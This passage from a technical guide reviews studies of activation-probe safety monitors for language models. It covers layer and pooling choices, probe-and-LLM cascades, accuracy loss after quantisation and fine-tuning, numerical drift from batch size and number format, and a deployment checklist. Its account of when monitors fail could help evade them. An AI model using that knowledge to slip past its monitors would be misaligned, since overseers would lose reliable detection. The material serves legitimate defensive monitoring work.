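Kramár and colleagues also trained each design from 100 random starting points. Picking the best start on validation data reduced the weighted test error by a median of 0.3 percentage points, much less than the gap of nearly 4 points between the mean-pooled linear probe and the best design. The linear baseline may be somewhat weak because the researchers had tuned its training for larger probes. On a set of public classification tasks, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an ordinary logistic regression.

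The paper doesn't compare layers, so it doesn't show whether the middle layer is best or how much accuracy another layer would add. It does show that pooling and training data can each change recall on long inputs by more than 80 points at the same layer. A different layer is unlikely to fix the linear probe, because averaging over a long input dilutes a short request at any layer. Developers whose service accepts very long inputs should choose the pooling method first, then use it in the layer sweep.

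The researchers also combined the selected probe with a language model in a cascade. The probe alone classifies cases where its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. Referring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case had a lower error than Flash. The error bars are wide, and the researchers obtained the cascade results by trying different thresholds on the test data, so the advantage may be smaller in practice. Here, as in Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage arrangement, adding a second classifier is probably a better use of effort than refining the choice between two similar layers, and layer choice alone does not secure a monitor against determined users.

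### After the model changes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes at six depths of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. Some updates quantised the model, storing its numbers with fewer bits. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model. AUROC fell by at least 0.05, which Duan counted as a large drop, in 1.9% of cases after quantisation, 43% after LoRA and 54% after QLoRA.

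These cases aren't all independent, because Duan trained five probes on overlapping samples for each setting. The 720 LoRA results come from only 144 combinations of model, task, adapter and layer, so the reported confidence intervals are too narrow. The gap between 2% and 43% is still far too large to be noise.

Quantisation had little effect at any depth tested. QLoRA reduced probe accuracy most around the middle layers, which sweeps often select. Retraining the probes on the updated model recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the damage isn't a strong reason to avoid those layers. In a smaller test, Duan also found that realigning the new model's hidden states without using labels repaired all 111 cases that needed repair. The experiment didn't include either model's final layer.

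The frequency of large drops also depended on the type of monitor. They occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful prompts, and 8% for probes that tell unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them. AUROC understated the practical damage, since for harmful prompts the median AUROC fell by only 0.024 while recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The recall figure is a rough estimate because, with about 150 harmless test examples, the threshold depends on one or two false positives.

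Other studies show that probes can still work after fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes trained on base models still worked after those models were fine-tuned on a stronger model's reasoning, even though the internal representation had changed. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested probes for harmful behaviour on fine-tuned models other than the ones they were trained on, in 30 pairings. All 30 beat chance, and transfer was best at layers 32 to 48, about where the probes also worked best on the models they were trained on. A developer can't assume that an old probe will work or fail on a new model, but can quickly check by scoring it there.

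A probe that still ranks texts well after a model update may need a new threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that safety fine-tuning changed the error rates at a fixed threshold more than the same amount of general fine-tuning did. The paper also cites work in which pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, reduced the share of prompts that a fixed threshold flagged. An unexplained fall in alarms after an update could therefore come from the threshold rather than from better behaviour by users.

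After quantisation, rescoring the probe and resetting the threshold is usually enough. After fine-tuning, the developer should repeat the whole sweep, because another layer may have become better, as happened in Jiao and Anderson's fine-tuned models, and retraining the probe at the old layer won't reveal this. A replacement model with a different architecture needs new probes.

### Numerical differences between training and serving

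Hidden states can change slightly even when the model's weights don't. A GPU may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once, and because it rounds the results, the order can change the total. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured the effect on 768 probes for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes read layer 3 and the layers at 50%, 75% and 100% depth. Khatri trained each probe with one batch size and number format, then tested it with others.

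At the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 points. At the final layer, 0.076% of individual verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The average change varied more by token position, from 0.04 to 0.37 points, than by layer. Averaged over all token positions, accuracy changed by 0.18 to 0.28 points depending on the layer, a difference so small that rounding is no reason to prefer one layer to another.

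Probes on generated text are less stable because rounding can change which token the model selects. With the 16-bit bfloat16 format, changing the batch size changed the token at position 20 in a quarter of the answers. Across all settings, 12.9% of verdicts at that position changed when the generated tokens differed, compared with 0.15% when they matched. A changed verdict isn't necessarily an error when the tokens differed, because the probe was reading different text.

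Overall accuracy did not reflect most of the changes. At token 20, 2.8% of verdicts changed but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so developers should compare verdicts text by text. The tasks were film-review sentiment and spam, but Khatri expects safety monitors with strict thresholds to be more sensitive. Gemma-3-4B in float16 produced invalid numbers at layers 17, 26 and 34, although layer 3 still gave usable values for the prompt.

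### Acceptance checklist

1. Hold out each source in turn. Accept a layer that ranks near the top on most sources and does not collapse on any.
2. Report recall at the planned false positive rate for every held-out source, beside a bag-of-words baseline.
3. Include harmless texts that sound harmful, and set the threshold on traffic like the service's own.
4. Test inputs as long as the service allows, with the harmful part near the start, in the middle and near the end.
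5. Run the probe with the production software, batch sizes and number format. Check for invalid values and count changed verdicts.
6. Decide which scores to refer to a slower classifier, and confirm that it can handle the volume.
7. Save the test set and the old scores. Rescore after every model update, reset the threshold if needed, and repeat the full sweep after fine-tuning.
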